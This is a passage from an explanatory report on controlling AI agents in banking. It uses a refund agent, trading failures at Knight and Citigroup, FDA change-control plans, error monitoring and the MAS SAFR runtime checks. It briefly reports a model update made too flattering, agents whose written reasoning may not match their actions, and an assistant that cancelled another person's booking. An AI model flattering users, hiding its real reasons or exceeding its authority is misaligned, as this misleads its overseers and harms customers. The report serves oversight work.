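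Changes in permissions are easy to miss because the software stays the same. Steptoe notes that an agent's risk can change materially when it gains authority or access to customer data, even if the model doesn't change. Changes in memory are even easier to miss because no one decides to make them. The validators could run the repeat tests once with a copy of the agent's current memory and once with an empty one. If the answers differ, the memory is affecting decisions.

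### What repeat tests can detect

The repeat tests might consist of 3,000 requests, including rare cases, attacks and every kind of request that an earlier version got wrong. These tests would probably reveal a large change, since an agent whose error rate had risen from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 would make about 30 errors instead of three. They could miss a smaller change. A version with twice the approved error rate would make six errors on average, but would have a 15% chance of making three or fewer.

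Small declines in performance can also add up. If the bank accepts each version as long as its error rate is no more than 10% above the previous version's, ten updates could multiply the rate by 2.6 without failing any comparison. The validators should therefore compare every new version with both the previous version and the one they originally approved.

Developers who see the same tests repeatedly will learn to pass them, even if they don't mean to. It helps to keep the test requests secret from developers and to replace some of them before each round of testing.

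### What providers' updates have done

A change to Equifax's server code harmed lenders' customers, although the lenders had changed nothing themselves. Even an improvement requires a new local check. Epic's second sepsis model was more accurate than its first, but a hospital that switched to it couldn't assume that its old alarm setting would catch the same share of patients.

Neither case involved a language model, but in April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, days after releasing it because it had made the model too flattering and agreeable. OpenAI's standard pre-release tests had not detected the problem. A similar update could make the refund agent more likely to pay customers who insist that they are right, and a provider that tests general conversation might never notice.

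### Agreeing changes in advance

Full revalidation after every new model version would be slow and expensive. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has dealt with a similar problem in medical software. Manufacturers generally need a new FDA review before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. AI software can improve every time its maker retrains it on new data, so this rule could require a review for each improvement.

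The FDA can authorize changes to a device in advance through a *predetermined change control plan*, which Congress gave a legal basis in December 2022. A manufacturer can choose to submit a plan with the device, and the FDA reviews the two together. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without returning to the FDA, if it follows the agreed method and the results meet the agreed standard. FDA (2024) divided the plan into three parts, which remain in the current edition, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

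The first part describes the changes. The FDA wants a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test, all within the device's intended use. The description also covers how often changes will happen, whether software or people will make them, and whether every device will get the same version.

The test protocol covers data, retraining, performance tests and the release of updates. The manufacturer has to keep its test data away from the people developing the model and set the pass marks in advance. It compares each new version with both the original and the latest one. If a version fails, the manufacturer records the failure and doesn't release that version. It may retest only if it finds that the failure had a cause unrelated to the plan.

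That condition would be especially important for agents, because their results vary from run to run. If a bank allowed unexplained retests, a version with only a 20% chance of passing each time would have a 67% chance of passing at least once in five attempts, and more attempts would raise that chance further.

The third part is an impact assessment. It compares the benefits and risks of each change and describes how one change affects another, what happens if the manufacturer makes them all, and how they affect the rest of the device.

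FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar on the plans, gives the example of an imaging system that highlights possible cancers. Its authorised plan allows retraining to make detection faster, as long as accuracy stays above a set level. After retraining, the model is 20% faster with statistically equivalent accuracy, so the manufacturer can release the new version without another review. The manufacturer then wants to use the system with a different dose of the imaging drug. The plan doesn't cover dose changes, so this one needs a new submission.

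### When someone else controls the model

The manufacturer in that example decides what to change, retrains the model and chooses the release date. The bank with the refund agent does none of this for its language model. It can still write a useful plan, but only part of the FDA's design applies.

The bank can't control the provider's retraining or describe the next update in advance, but it can specify what must stay the same, such as the agent's tools, permissions and spending limits, and set the tests for a new version. The plan might allow a new version from the same provider if it passes 3,000 repeat tests, spends three days deciding live requests without authority to pay, and then handles 500 small refunds a day for six days. The impact assessment would cover the fraud-flagging agent, because it reads the refund agent's records.

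This only works if the bank can keep using version 4.2 while it tests version 4.3. If the provider replaces 4.2 immediately, customers will deal with 4.3 before the bank has its test results. The bank's contract should therefore let it choose a fixed version and require the provider to give notice of changes and keep the old version available long enough for the tests.

Without those terms, the bank has to detect the change and stop the agent. Narayanan and Nagaraj suggest checking the provider's version number every hour for tier 1 agents, every day for tier 2 and every week for tier 3. If the number has changed, the bank suspends the agent until it passes validation again. A daily check is not enough here, as with the refund agent's instructions, and even an hourly check would miss a change the provider made without altering the number. The bank would still receive 50,000 requests a day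 during a suspension, so it also needs a tested substitute to handle them.

The FDA hasn't solved this problem either. At the webinar, FDA staff said the guidance applied to generative AI but made no specific recommendations for it. An FDA advisory committee acknowledged that manufacturers might struggle to provide performance evidence, such as error and hallucination rates, for devices built on another company's model. According to the FDA minutes, one speaker suggested tracking the device's performance and validating changes to the underlying model separately.

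In 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* reports that the paper includes a separate question on vendors' updates to their models. The FDA has also proposed that developers voluntarily give it confidential information about their models, according to MedTech Dive. That could help the FDA judge an update, but the hospital or bank using the model would still need its own tests.

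### Counting confirmed errors

Some changes will get past the tests or happen without anyone knowing, so the bank also has to watch the results. The simplest method is to count confirmed errors each day and raise an alarm when there are too many.

The refund agent makes 50 errors a day. Suppose the bank confirms a tenth of them within a day of payment, mostly because customers complain. The expected count is then 5, but the actual count will vary. If errors are independent, it follows a Poisson distribution, in which the chance of exactly *k* confirmed errors is

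5ᵏ × e⁻⁵ / *k*!

Adding up these chances shows how often each alarm level would be reached by luck. Repeating the calculation with an average of 10 shows how quickly each level would detect a doubled error rate.

| Alarm sounds at | False alarms | Average time to catch a doubled error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | One in 31 days | 1.8 days |
| 12 or more | One in about 180 days | 3.3 days |
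| 14 or more | One in about four years | 7.4 days |

An alarm at 12 is a reasonable compromise. Staff won't learn to ignore it over two false alarms a year, and 3.3 days at the doubled error rate means about 165 extra wrong refunds, worth £6,600. If an update multiplied the error rate by ten, the expected count would be 50 and the alarm would almost certainly sound on the first day.

The alarm level should change with the number of refunds. On a day with 70,000 refunds, the expected count is 7, and an alarm level of 12 would cause a false alarm on about one such day in 19.

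Errors that arrive in groups also cause false alarms. If one shop's faulty records always produced errors in pairs, the average could still be 5 a day, but there would be a false alarm about every 24 days. The bank can reduce false alarms by counting errors with the same cause as one incident, or by setting the alarm level from its own past counts instead of the formula.

### Late and missing reports

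Most errors take longer than a day to confirm, which can make recent results look better than they are. Suppose the agent makes about 50 errors every day, and the bank confirms 10% of them within a day and 60% within a month. The bank will know of only about 5 errors from yesterday but about 30 from a day last month. It should compare yesterday's count with the counts it had for earlier days after the same delay.

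The count also depends on how many errors people report and how quickly staff confirm them. If the agent's error rate doubles to 100 a day but the complaints team falls behind and confirms only 5% of errors within a day, the count is still 5 and the alarm doesn't go off. The bank should therefore monitor the complaints backlog too.

Some errors may never be reported. Few customers complain about being overpaid, so an update that made the agent too generous could reduce complaints while costing the bank much more. Waiting longer for complaints wouldn't reveal these errors, so the bank needs a way to find them without relying on reports.

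### Changes in the agent's reasoning

Narayanan and Nagaraj propose monitoring the agent's written reasoning, which is available immediately. Software converts each piece of reasoning into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The average from the validation runs serves as a baseline, and the software measures how far the average of the latest 100 live runs has moved from it:

*D* = 1 − cos(θ)

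Here θ is the angle between the two averages, so *D* is zero when they point in the same direction. If the departure is moderate, a validator reads a random sample of the agent's recent reasoning. If *D* is more than 1.5 times the alarm level, or a tier 2 agent's moderate alarm is still unresolved after five days, the agent stops and needs a full revalidation.

Narayanan and Nagaraj found that a common method of setting the alarm level, which compares two halves of the validation sample, wrongly flagged about 90% of unchanged tier 1 agents instead of the intended 5%. This happened because the live sample was smaller than either half and therefore varied more. Matching the sample sizes fixed the problem. In their simulation, the corrected monitor flagged all seven altered agents and none of the ten unaltered ones, but the data were synthetic and the alterations large.

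The refund agent completes 100 runs in less than three minutes, so if the bank tested every batch of 100 at the proposed 1% false alarm rate for tier 2, it would get five false alarms a day. The average could also hide serious faults, because an update that spoiled one refund in 100 would barely change it. Since written reasoning may not reflect why an agent acted, the agent could start paying the wrong people while its explanations stayed much the same. The method might give an early warning of a broad change, but it can't replace checking the payments.

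### Random checks of completed refunds

The bank can find unreported errors by choosing completed refunds at random and working out what each customer was owed. The sample is as likely to include overpayments as equally common underpayments, whether or not anyone complains. According to Applied Clinical Trials (2026), the FDA's discussion paper includes a similar check, in which clinicians review samples of a medical device's real inputs and outputs.

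If staff checked 500 refunds a day, an alarm set at four or more errors in a day would go off falsely about once every 570 days. On average, it would catch a tenfold increase in the error rate in 1.4 days but take 53 days to catch a doubling, which the count of confirmed errors would catch in 3.3 days. The bank should use both the sample and the count, because the count reacts faster to errors that customers report and the sample includes those they don't.

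The sample also helps the bank interpret the count. After 20 days, staff would have checked 10,000 refunds and found about ten errors, and they could see how many of those customers had complained. Ten cases are too few for a precise estimate, but if seven were overpayments and none had led to a complaint, the bank would know that its count was missing an important kind of error.

The bank should check a larger share of large refunds than of small ones. Suppose 1,000 of the day's refunds are above £150 and 49,000 are below, and staff check 250 from each group. Each error found among the large refunds would then represent about four in that group (1,000 / 250), while each error found among the small ones would represent about 196 (49,000 / 250). The bank has to apply these weights when it estimates the overall error rate, or the large refunds will count too heavily in the result.

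Reviewers should work out the correct refund before they see the agent's explanation, since a plausible explanation could persuade them to accept a wrong amount. Innolitics reports that the FDA has asked whether AI agents could do some of this monitoring for medical devices. If the bank used a second agent to monitor refunds, people would still need to re-check some of the refunds it passed, because a second language model may accept the same wrong answers as the first.

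## What did electronic trading learn about stopping fast systems?

Counting confirmed errors would reveal a doubled error rate in the refund agent in about three days, which is soon enough when the extra errors cost the bank £2,000 a day. Three days would be much too long if a fault made the agent pay ten unwarranted refunds every second. Stock market firms have long used software that acts this fast, and regulators have published detailed accounts of two of its failures.

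### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

In 2012 the US broker Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. A router called SMARS split its customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. On 1 August SMARS received 212 small customer orders and sent out millions. In about 45 minutes it made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, and Knight lost over $460 million.

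The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) traced the fault to an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but left in its router (*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, 2013). A counter had made Power Peg stop sending orders once a customer's order was complete. The SEC found that Knight moved the counter to another part of the program in 2005 and didn't retest Power Peg afterwards. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

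In July 2012 Knight wrote new code so that customers could join a New York Stock Exchange programme starting on 1 August. The code reused a flag (a yes-or-no setting) that had once switched on Power Peg. Knight meant to replace Power Peg with the new code on all eight of the router's servers, but a technician missed one. On that server, orders with the flag switched on Power Peg. Its counter no longer worked, so it kept trading long after the customers' orders were complete.

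From about 8:01 a.m. until the market opened at 9:30, an internal system had sent Knight staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". These emails were a warning, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

When the market opened, senior staff at Knight saw a large position building up in an account whose holdings included trades the systems couldn't match to a customer's order. The account had a limit of $2 million, but nothing stopped the router when the account passed it. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy and $3.15 billion of short positions. Together, these positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so an automatic block at $2 million would have taken effect almost immediately.

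Engineers then looked for the cause while the router kept trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which let incoming orders switch on Power Peg on those servers too.

| When | What went wrong | Missing control |
|---|---|---|
| 2003–2005 | Old code stayed on live servers and lost its counter | A rule that staff delete or retest unused code |
| Late July 2012 | The new code didn't reach one server | A check by a second technician |
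| From 8:01 a.m. | Staff overlooked 97 error messages | Alerts that somebody has to answer |
| From 9:30 a.m. | The router sent far more orders than it needed | A comparison of orders going in and coming out |
| Soon afterwards | An account passed its $2 million limit | A limit that blocks further orders |
| Until trading stopped | Engineers made the fault worse on a live system | A written rule on when to disconnect |

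The SEC said that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the event. That check would have caught only one kind of fault, whereas comparing the orders that entered the router with those that left it would have caught any fault that multiplied orders, including faults nobody had imagined. The bank could similarly compare the number of refunds its agent pays with the number of requests it receives. Requests average about 520 every 15 minutes, so 9,000 payments in that time would be obviously wrong, and software could detect this without interpreting any customer messages.

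### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

Ten years later, a typing mistake caused a similar problem at Citigroup. On 2 May 2022 a trader in London wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset the risk of a client's trade. The order form had one box for the dollar value and another for the number of units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the box for units. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the form created a basket of orders to sell 349 stocks, worth $444 billion in total.

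The UK's FCA investigated, as did the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and large investment firms. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) explains why the trader didn't notice the error. The trader checked the size of the basket in a field that normally shows the number of units multiplied by the index price. But the price feed had failed and the software used −1 as the price, so the field showed −58,000,000, which looked like the intended amount. Other fields showed the true total, but the trader didn't check them.

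A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) says 65 of them were hard blocks, which no trader could override. The rest were soft blocks, which a trader could dismiss. The whole list filled 40 screens, but one click on "Override soft warnings" dismissed all the soft blocks at once. The warning about the basket's total value was at the bottom, and because of the missing price it showed only that the value couldn't be found. A last confirmation box showed the total still going ahead, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

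| Stage | Stock orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket created by mistake | 349 | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard blocks | 58 | $248 billion |
| Rejected by the trading system | 7 | $7 billion |
| Suspended automatically after trading began | 242 | $163 billion |
| Still free to trade | 42 | $24.6 billion |
| Sold before the trader cancelled | Parts of 283 | $1.4 billion |

Automatic controls held back about 94% of the basket's value. The remaining sales coincided with a fall of just over 4% in an index of European shares, and Citigroup lost $48 million. The loss would probably have been much larger if the trader hadn't chosen an algorithm that spread the sales over the rest of the day. In nearly 14 minutes, the algorithm sold less than 1% of the $189 billion of shares it had received. The regulators later fined Citigroup a total of £61.6 million.

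Several of the limits were too loose. The hard block on a single stock order was $2 billion, more than 30 times the value of the entire basket the trader meant to sell. Another control suspended trading in a stock if its price moved 15% after the order arrived. Citigroup had raised that threshold from 5% during the market turmoil of March 2020 and hadn't reviewed it since.

The London desk also had no hard block on a basket's total value, although the equivalent desk in New York had used one since 2013. The FCA found that such a block would have prevented the incident. Similarly, Knight could automatically shut down some of one trading group's strategies when they lost too much, but had no such control for its router. Both firms already had a suitable control elsewhere, so a bank that adds a limit to one agent should check its register for other agents that need the same limit.

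Staff monitoring the trades in real time didn't catch the mistake either. The team that normally watched in-house trades was on leave. The desk covering for it received 284 alerts about very large orders but didn't escalate them, even as it called colleagues and checked news services to find out why the market was falling. Another team's software filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts. That team emailed the covering desk at 9:31, about 20 minutes after the trader found the mistake and cancelled the orders.

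### Estimating the loss before a stop

If a faulty system takes *r* harmful actions a second, it takes *r* × *t* of them in *t* seconds. If each one costs *l* on average, the loss before somebody stops it is

*r* × *l* × *t*

where *t* is the time to detect the fault, plus the time to decide what to do, plus the time to halt the system.

Suppose the refund agent starts paying ten unwarranted £40 refunds a second, and it takes 15 minutes to stop it. The bank loses £360,000 (10 × £40 × 900). Neither spending limit in the agent's register entry would prevent this. Every refund is below the £200 cap, and on an ordinary day the agent uses £2 million of its £2.5 million daily limit, so the remaining £500,000 would cover the whole loss.

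Dividing *t* into its parts shows that the two trading firms needed different remedies. Citigroup's orders began trading at 8:56:40. The trader saw that something was wrong at 9:07 and, after several attempts, finished cancelling the orders at 9:10:30. Detection took about three-quarters of that time. The remaining three and a half minutes would still have cost about $12 million if the loss built up evenly.

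Knight's senior staff saw a problem as soon as the market opened, so better alarms would have helped little by then. They spent most of the 45 minutes trying to diagnose and fix the fault, while the firm lost an average of about $10 million a minute. Knight would have lost far less if it had disconnected the router first and looked for the cause afterwards.

The formula gives only a rough estimate, because the rate and the loss per action can change. For example, Knight's attempted repair activated the fault on more servers, and the firm's trades also moved prices. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight's trades made up over half of the volume.

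### Limits before an order leaves the firm

The US already had a rule against this kind of failure. The SEC adopted its market access rule, *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access*, in November 2010, and it had applied to Knight for more than a year. The rule requires brokers to block orders that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, as well as orders that appear to be mistakes, such as those that have an unusual price or size or duplicate an earlier order. Knight paid $12 million in the first enforcement case under the rule, according to the SEC (2013). The rule is still in force, and FINRA, the US brokers' self-regulatory body, still publishes advice on complying with it in *Market Access Rule*.

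A firm needs limits on both the size of each order and total exposure. Knight's trades averaged only about 100 shares each, so a limit on order size would have let nearly all of them through, while a cap on total exposure would have stopped them.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016) requires controls before an order leaves the firm, real-time alerts during trading, and further controls afterwards. The UK has kept its own version. In February 2026 ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, issued guidance on these requirements in its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026). The guidance isn't binding, but according to CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, it treats hard blocks as mandatory and soft blocks as only recommended. Citigroup's 711 warnings support that distinction. According to Deloitte's *Mind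 the gaps*, firms should also check orders cumulatively, so that nobody can avoid a limit by splitting a large order into small ones. The refund agent could do this without any bad intent, for example by settling a £600 claim with three payments of £200.

Limits also depend on the data they use. FINRA describes a sensible practice of keeping a substitute, such as the previous day's closing price, in case a price is missing. Citigroup's software used −1 for missing prices. If the bank's software can't work out the value of a refund, it should block the payment.

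People shouldn't be able to change the limits on their own work without someone else's approval. The PRA found that Citigroup's traders had made 985 changes to one order-size limit in just over a year without the required approval. For the same reason, risk staff at the bank using the refund agent should control the agent's limits, and the agent's credentials shouldn't let it change them.

A block can also cause harm if only half of a transaction then goes through. In May 2018 a Citigroup client wanted to transfer 3.5 million shares from another bank, which required Citigroup to buy and sell the same number at the same price. The exchange rejected both orders because they exceeded its size limit. Staff noticed only the rejected purchase, split it in two and sent the first part, for 2 million shares, without a matching sale. The purchase pushed up the price, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million.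 The refund agent might tell a customer the money is on its way just before a limit blocks the payment, so the bank should hold back the message as well.

### What an hourly cap would cost

A cap on the number of refunds per hour would limit the loss even if nobody noticed the fault. With a cap of 3,000, the faulty agent would have to stop after five minutes, having lost at most £120,000. The bank handles about 2,080 genuine requests in an average hour, but if a tenth of the day's requests arrived in the busiest hour, there would be 5,000, and the cap would make 2,000 customers wait.

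| Limit on refunds | Most the bank could lose in 15 minutes | Effect in an hour with 5,000 genuine requests |
|---|---|---|
| None | £360,000 | None |
| 6,000 an hour | £240,000 | None |
| 3,000 an hour | £120,000 | 2,000 refunds wait |
| 50 a minute | £30,000 | At least 2,000 wait, and short bursts cause delays in quieter hours too |

The cap slows the loss but doesn't end it, since the agent can pay another 3,000 wrong refunds in the next hour. If the count restarts on the hour, a fault that begins at 9:55 after a quiet hour could use up most of two hours' allowances by 10:05 and cost nearly £240,000. The software can avoid this by counting the refunds paid in the previous 60 minutes.

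Another option is a short delay before payment. If the bank held every refund for ten minutes before sending it, and the stop also cancelled held refunds, a stop after 15 minutes would miss only the refunds from the first five minutes. The loss would again be £120,000, but genuine customers would wait only ten minutes, even at the busiest time. For most refunds, that seems better than a tight cap.

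### Stop functions and trading halts

Under the EU regulation, a trading firm must be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately, on every exchange it uses. The European Commission calls this "kill functionality". It can't reverse completed trades, so Citigroup's trader could cancel the remaining orders but not the $1.4 billion of sales. The equivalent for an agent is a stop function, which halts the agent and withdraws its access so that a restarted agent or a copy of it can't continue making payments.

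To stop only the faulty system, staff have to know which one it is. Under the EU regulation, a firm should therefore always know which algorithm, trader or client is responsible for an order. Knight held positions from several sources in one account, so staff couldn't quickly tell where the new ones were coming from. The bank avoids this problem because the refund agent has separate credentials.

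Staff also need to know when to use the stop function. The SEC said that Knight's engineers had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. The bank could tell the payments duty manager to stop the refund agent whenever it pays more than twice as many refunds as it receives requests, without waiting for an explanation. A false alarm would delay some refunds, but waiting would cost £24,000 a minute in the example above.

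Exchanges provide further safeguards. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires them to manage volatility, for example by pausing trading when prices move sharply, and to have policies on suspending a member's access and cancelling trades. In the United States, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 share index normally halts all share trading for 15 minutes.

Market-wide halts mainly protect other investors and often come too late to help the firm that made the mistake. The European index fell by just over 4% during Citigroup's sales, which wouldn't have triggered a halt set at 7%. Knight's unwanted purchases were only somewhat larger than its short sales, so its trades could have pushed some shares up and others down without moving an index much. A card network or AI provider could similarly suspend many banks' agents at once if a fault affected them all,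 but it might never notice 9,000 wrong refunds at a single bank.

### Annual reviews

The US rule requires brokers to review their controls at least once a year, and the chief executive must certify that they comply. In the UK, trading firms must assess themselves annually and have senior managers review the results, according to the law firm Charles Russell Speechlys. They must also test their algorithms under extreme but plausible market conditions. The UK text, last updated in October 2025, requires firms to establish testing methods before they deploy or substantially update an algorithm, as the European Commission's original did.

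Knight's chief executive signed his certificate in March 2012, less than five months before the failure. Because of a drafting error he didn't notice, he certified only that Knight had "processes" for complying. More seriously, in the work behind the certificate, staff had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned.

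Knight had also received a warning in October 2011, when a trading desk accidentally used test data to quote live prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight corrected that system but didn't consider whether its other systems could send mistaken orders.

A better review would start from a possible failure and ask what would stop it. For the refund agent, reviewers could send ten wrong refunds a second through a copy of the payment system and time the response. The test should include every system that a payment passes through. Citigroup had tested its systems one at a time, and the PRA said that following trades across several systems could have revealed gaps between them. The test would also give the bank a measured value for *t* in the formula.

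### Where the comparison with agents breaks down

Trading limits work because share orders are all alike. Each one names a stock and a quantity, and the stock usually has a market price, so software can calculate the firm's exposure almost instantly. Refunds are similar enough for the same methods to work. But an agent that handles complaints might waive a fee, change an address or tell a widow that she owes her late husband's debts. None of these actions has a market price, and a spending limit would miss the last two.

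The bank could instead limit the number of such actions, for example to 200 address changes a day. But correcting a misspelt street name would count the same toward that limit as a change that sends a new bank card to a thief. A limit low enough to prevent serious fraud might also stop the agent from doing much useful work.

The loss per action is also harder to estimate. Citigroup lost only about 3% of the value of the shares it sold by mistake, because buying them back cost only slightly more than it had sold them for. By contrast, the bank loses the whole £40 on an unwarranted refund unless it can recover the money, and it can't recover a customer's private information after sending it to a stranger. It might not learn the full loss for months, which makes it difficult to set a limit in advance.

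Stopping an agent can also leave more to sort out than cancelling share orders does. Once a trading firm has cancelled its remaining orders, it can list the shares it holds and decide what to do with them. An agent stopped halfway through a bereavement case may have closed the customer's account but not yet moved the direct debits, and somebody has to work out which steps remain.

Finally, these limits detect unusual amounts or speeds, not wrong decisions. If the refund agent paid its usual 50,000 refunds a day, averaging £40, but sent them all to the wrong customers, it would stay within every limit on size, speed and total spending.

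## How can each action be checked before it takes effect?

A runtime check automatically tests a proposed action before it takes effect. It can stop payments that go to the wrong customers but stay within limits on speed and spending. For example, before an agent issues a refund, software outside the agent could look up the original purchase and refuse to send the money to any card other than the one used for it.

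On 3 July 2026 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, published a detailed design for such checks in an industry white paper, *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime* (SAFR). PYMNTS's *Your Bank’s AI Agent May Need a Permission Slip* lists the eight companies that helped develop it: Ant International, Circle, HSBC, JPMorganChase, Manulife, Mastercard, OCBC and Visa. SAFR is a reference design that firms can build into their own systems. It is not regulatory guidance or a statement of what supervisors expect, and according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026), it doesn't indicate what future guidance will require.

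The white paper begins by observing that validators examine a model before launch and auditors examine it afterwards, but often nobody examines an action when an agent proposes it. Firms sometimes refer doubtful actions to people, but according to the white paper, this usually means "a notification, an email alert, or a dashboard flag" (quoted in Boksic, 2026, *SAFR Assumes You Have Treblle*), with no deadline and no record for auditors. Such messages can achieve little, as Knight Capital's 97 unread emails show.

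### One refund, from declaration to record

A customer writes that a shop charged her £40 twice. The refund agent finds both payments and decides that the bank owes her £40. Under SAFR, the agent must complete a *governance envelope* before it can pay her. Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* describes this as a structured record of what the agent intends to do, why, and on what evidence. Here, the envelope would contain the proposed payment, the reason for it, and an action trace, which lists the tools the agent called, the data it retrieved and the checks it made.

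The first of SAFR's four components, *agent identity*, matches the request to a registered agent and stops the process if there is no match. The second, the *controls repository*, is the bank's rulebook, drawn from its own policies, regulations, product rules and customers' mandates. Some controls give a definite answer, for example on whether the agent may pay refunds and whether this refund would exceed a limit. Boksic explains that others, such as checking whether the evidence in the envelope is good enough, are specific to AI and often give only a probability.

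The *disposition engine* then applies the controls and chooses one of four outcomes. SAFR calls a referral to a person "escalate".

| Outcome | Possible case for the refund agent |
|---|---|
| Auto-execute | The records show two identical £40 payments, and the money will go back to the same card |
| Observe | The refund looks valid, but it is the customer's fourth this month, so the payment goes through with a flag for later review |
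| Escalate | The shop's records contradict the customer's account |
| Deny | The proposed refund is larger than the original payment |

A bank sets the boundaries between these outcomes using five factors: how reversible the action is, how much money it involves, how badly it could affect the customer, how sensitive it is for regulators, and how unusual it is. A £40 refund to the customer's own card would probably go through automatically. An unusual £190 refund to a customer in financial difficulty might go to a person, even though it is below the bank's £200 cap.

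Last, the *audit log* records the envelope as the agent submitted it, the mandate, the rules applied, the outcome and the reasons for it, and how long each stage took. It includes refused payments, because an agent that tries to pay a stranger's account every day has a serious fault even if no money leaves the bank.

### What the pilots show

MAS reports that firms have applied SAFR to payments and treasury work, wealth management, and drafting material for clients. In the payments cases, agents carry out routine transactions within preset limits. Fintech News Singapore says the examples come from Mastercard, Ant International, Visa, Circle, Manulife, and OCBC and Bank of Singapore.

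These cases suggest that large firms can fit the design to several kinds of work, but they don't show that it prevents losses. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS publishes white paper on safeguards for AI agents in finance* (2026) and A-Team Insight's *MAS Moves Agentic AI Governance From Model Oversight to Runtime Control* describe what the agents do but give no figures for harmful actions blocked, legitimate ones refused or delay added. Nearly all the firms that supplied examples also helped to write the framework. A convincing trial would plant known faults among real requests and count how many the checks stopped, or compare similar agents with and without the checks.

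### Where to put the check

According to Fintech News Singapore, a firm can connect SAFR to an agent in two ways. In native integration, the agent produces the governance record before each action. In the gateway model, separate software intercepts the agent's requests to other systems. Native integration gives the check more information about the agent's reasons, but the firm has to be able to modify the agent. A gateway also works for purchased agents, although it may receive only the request for a £40 payment, not the reason for it. A bank could sensibly use both for the refund agent, with the agent declaring each action and the gateway enforcing the decision.

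A rule has little effect unless the system that carries out the action enforces it. SC Media's commentary *The API was built for applications* describes a man in Melbourne who asked his AI assistant to move him up the waiting list for a gym class. The booking system didn't check whether someone cancelling a reservation had the right to do so. The assistant cancelled the place of the person ahead of him and couldn't restore it. A bank has the same weakness if it puts its £200 refund cap only in the agent's instructions or on a screen that employees use, so the payment system itself should reject any refund above the cap.

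The payment system should also reject any refund that lacks an approval from the check, and each approval should cover only one payment. PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* reports that finance chiefs are starting to hold approvals outside the agent and tie them to the exact amount, recipient and account. An approval to refund £40 to one customer's card would then be invalid for £400 or for another card.

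All this assumes that the bank knows every route by which an agent can act. Hsu and colleagues warn that firms with a mixture of older systems may struggle to list all the tools an agent can use. If a firm can't produce this list when asked, Hsu and colleagues would scrutinize the agent closely, however little autonomy the firm claims it has.

### Identity and short-lived credentials

The check also needs reliable information about which agent is making a request, which is another reason to give each agent its own credentials. A September draft at the internet standards body IETF (2026) cites advice that every agent should have its own identity that others can verify cryptographically. The bank's platform could give each copy of the refund agent a secret digital key to sign its requests, and the payment system could verify the signature without knowing the key.

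What an agent may do for a particular customer depends on more than its identity. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) limits a customer-service payment agent to actions that the customer has authorised, the bank's representative has permission to take, *and* the task requires. The agent may pay any of the bank's customers when they ask, but while it handles one customer's request, it has no authority over anyone else's account.

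The bank can enforce this with a credential that covers a single case and soon expires. The IETF draft cites similar advice that authority should be limited to a session or period, should not be transferable between agents, and should never exceed that of the person who granted it. Expiry alone is a weak control, because a refund agent that paid ten unwarranted £40 refunds a second could still lose £120,000 before a five-minute credential expired. A credential that also allowed only one refund of up to £200 would limit the loss to £200 per case. The platform that issues credentials must then issue them only for genuine customer requests, or the agent could collect thousands.

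Short-lived credentials also make it easier to stop an agent. If the bank stops issuing them, the agent loses its remaining access within minutes, even if staff can't find every running copy.

### Rules written as code

A refund policy written for employees leaves room for interpretation. A runtime check needs conditions that software can test in the same way every time. For a refund of *a* pounds, three of these might be:

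*a* ≤ 200

*a* + *R* ≤ *P*

*a* + *D* + *H* ≤ 2,500,000

*P* is the original payment and *R* is the amount already refunded on it, so the second condition prevents the bank from refunding more than the customer paid, even in several instalments. *D* is the total paid in refunds today and *H* is the amount set aside for refunds in progress. The refund has to meet all three conditions and others that need no formula, such as going to the card used for the purchase.

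Writing a rule this way exposes ambiguities that somebody has to resolve. For example, "No refunds after 60 days" could mean 60 days from payment or from delivery. *Context Is Not Authority* (2026), which proposes SAGE-Fin, a control system for financial agents, sets out steps for adding a rule. Staff first describe the rule in conversation. Software converts it into a fixed form, which staff validate and try on test cases. The rule then runs in shadow mode, where it has no effect on real actions, before the firm deploys it with a way to undo the change.

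Shadow mode is useful because a badly written rule can do as much damage as a faulty agent. If a new rule would have blocked 600 of yesterday's 50,000 refunds, staff can read some of those cases before the rule affects any customer. They may find that most came from one shop that records dates in the American format, which the rule misread.

The rules should also match the mandate that the validators approved. Hsu and colleagues describe the mandate and the runtime controls as two halves of one mechanism, because outsiders need a published mandate to inspect the limits and the controls are needed to enforce them. In their example, a bank's agent handles payment problems but is not allowed to move money. When the agent tries to, the control software blocks the request and logs the attempt.

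### Limits that count earlier payments

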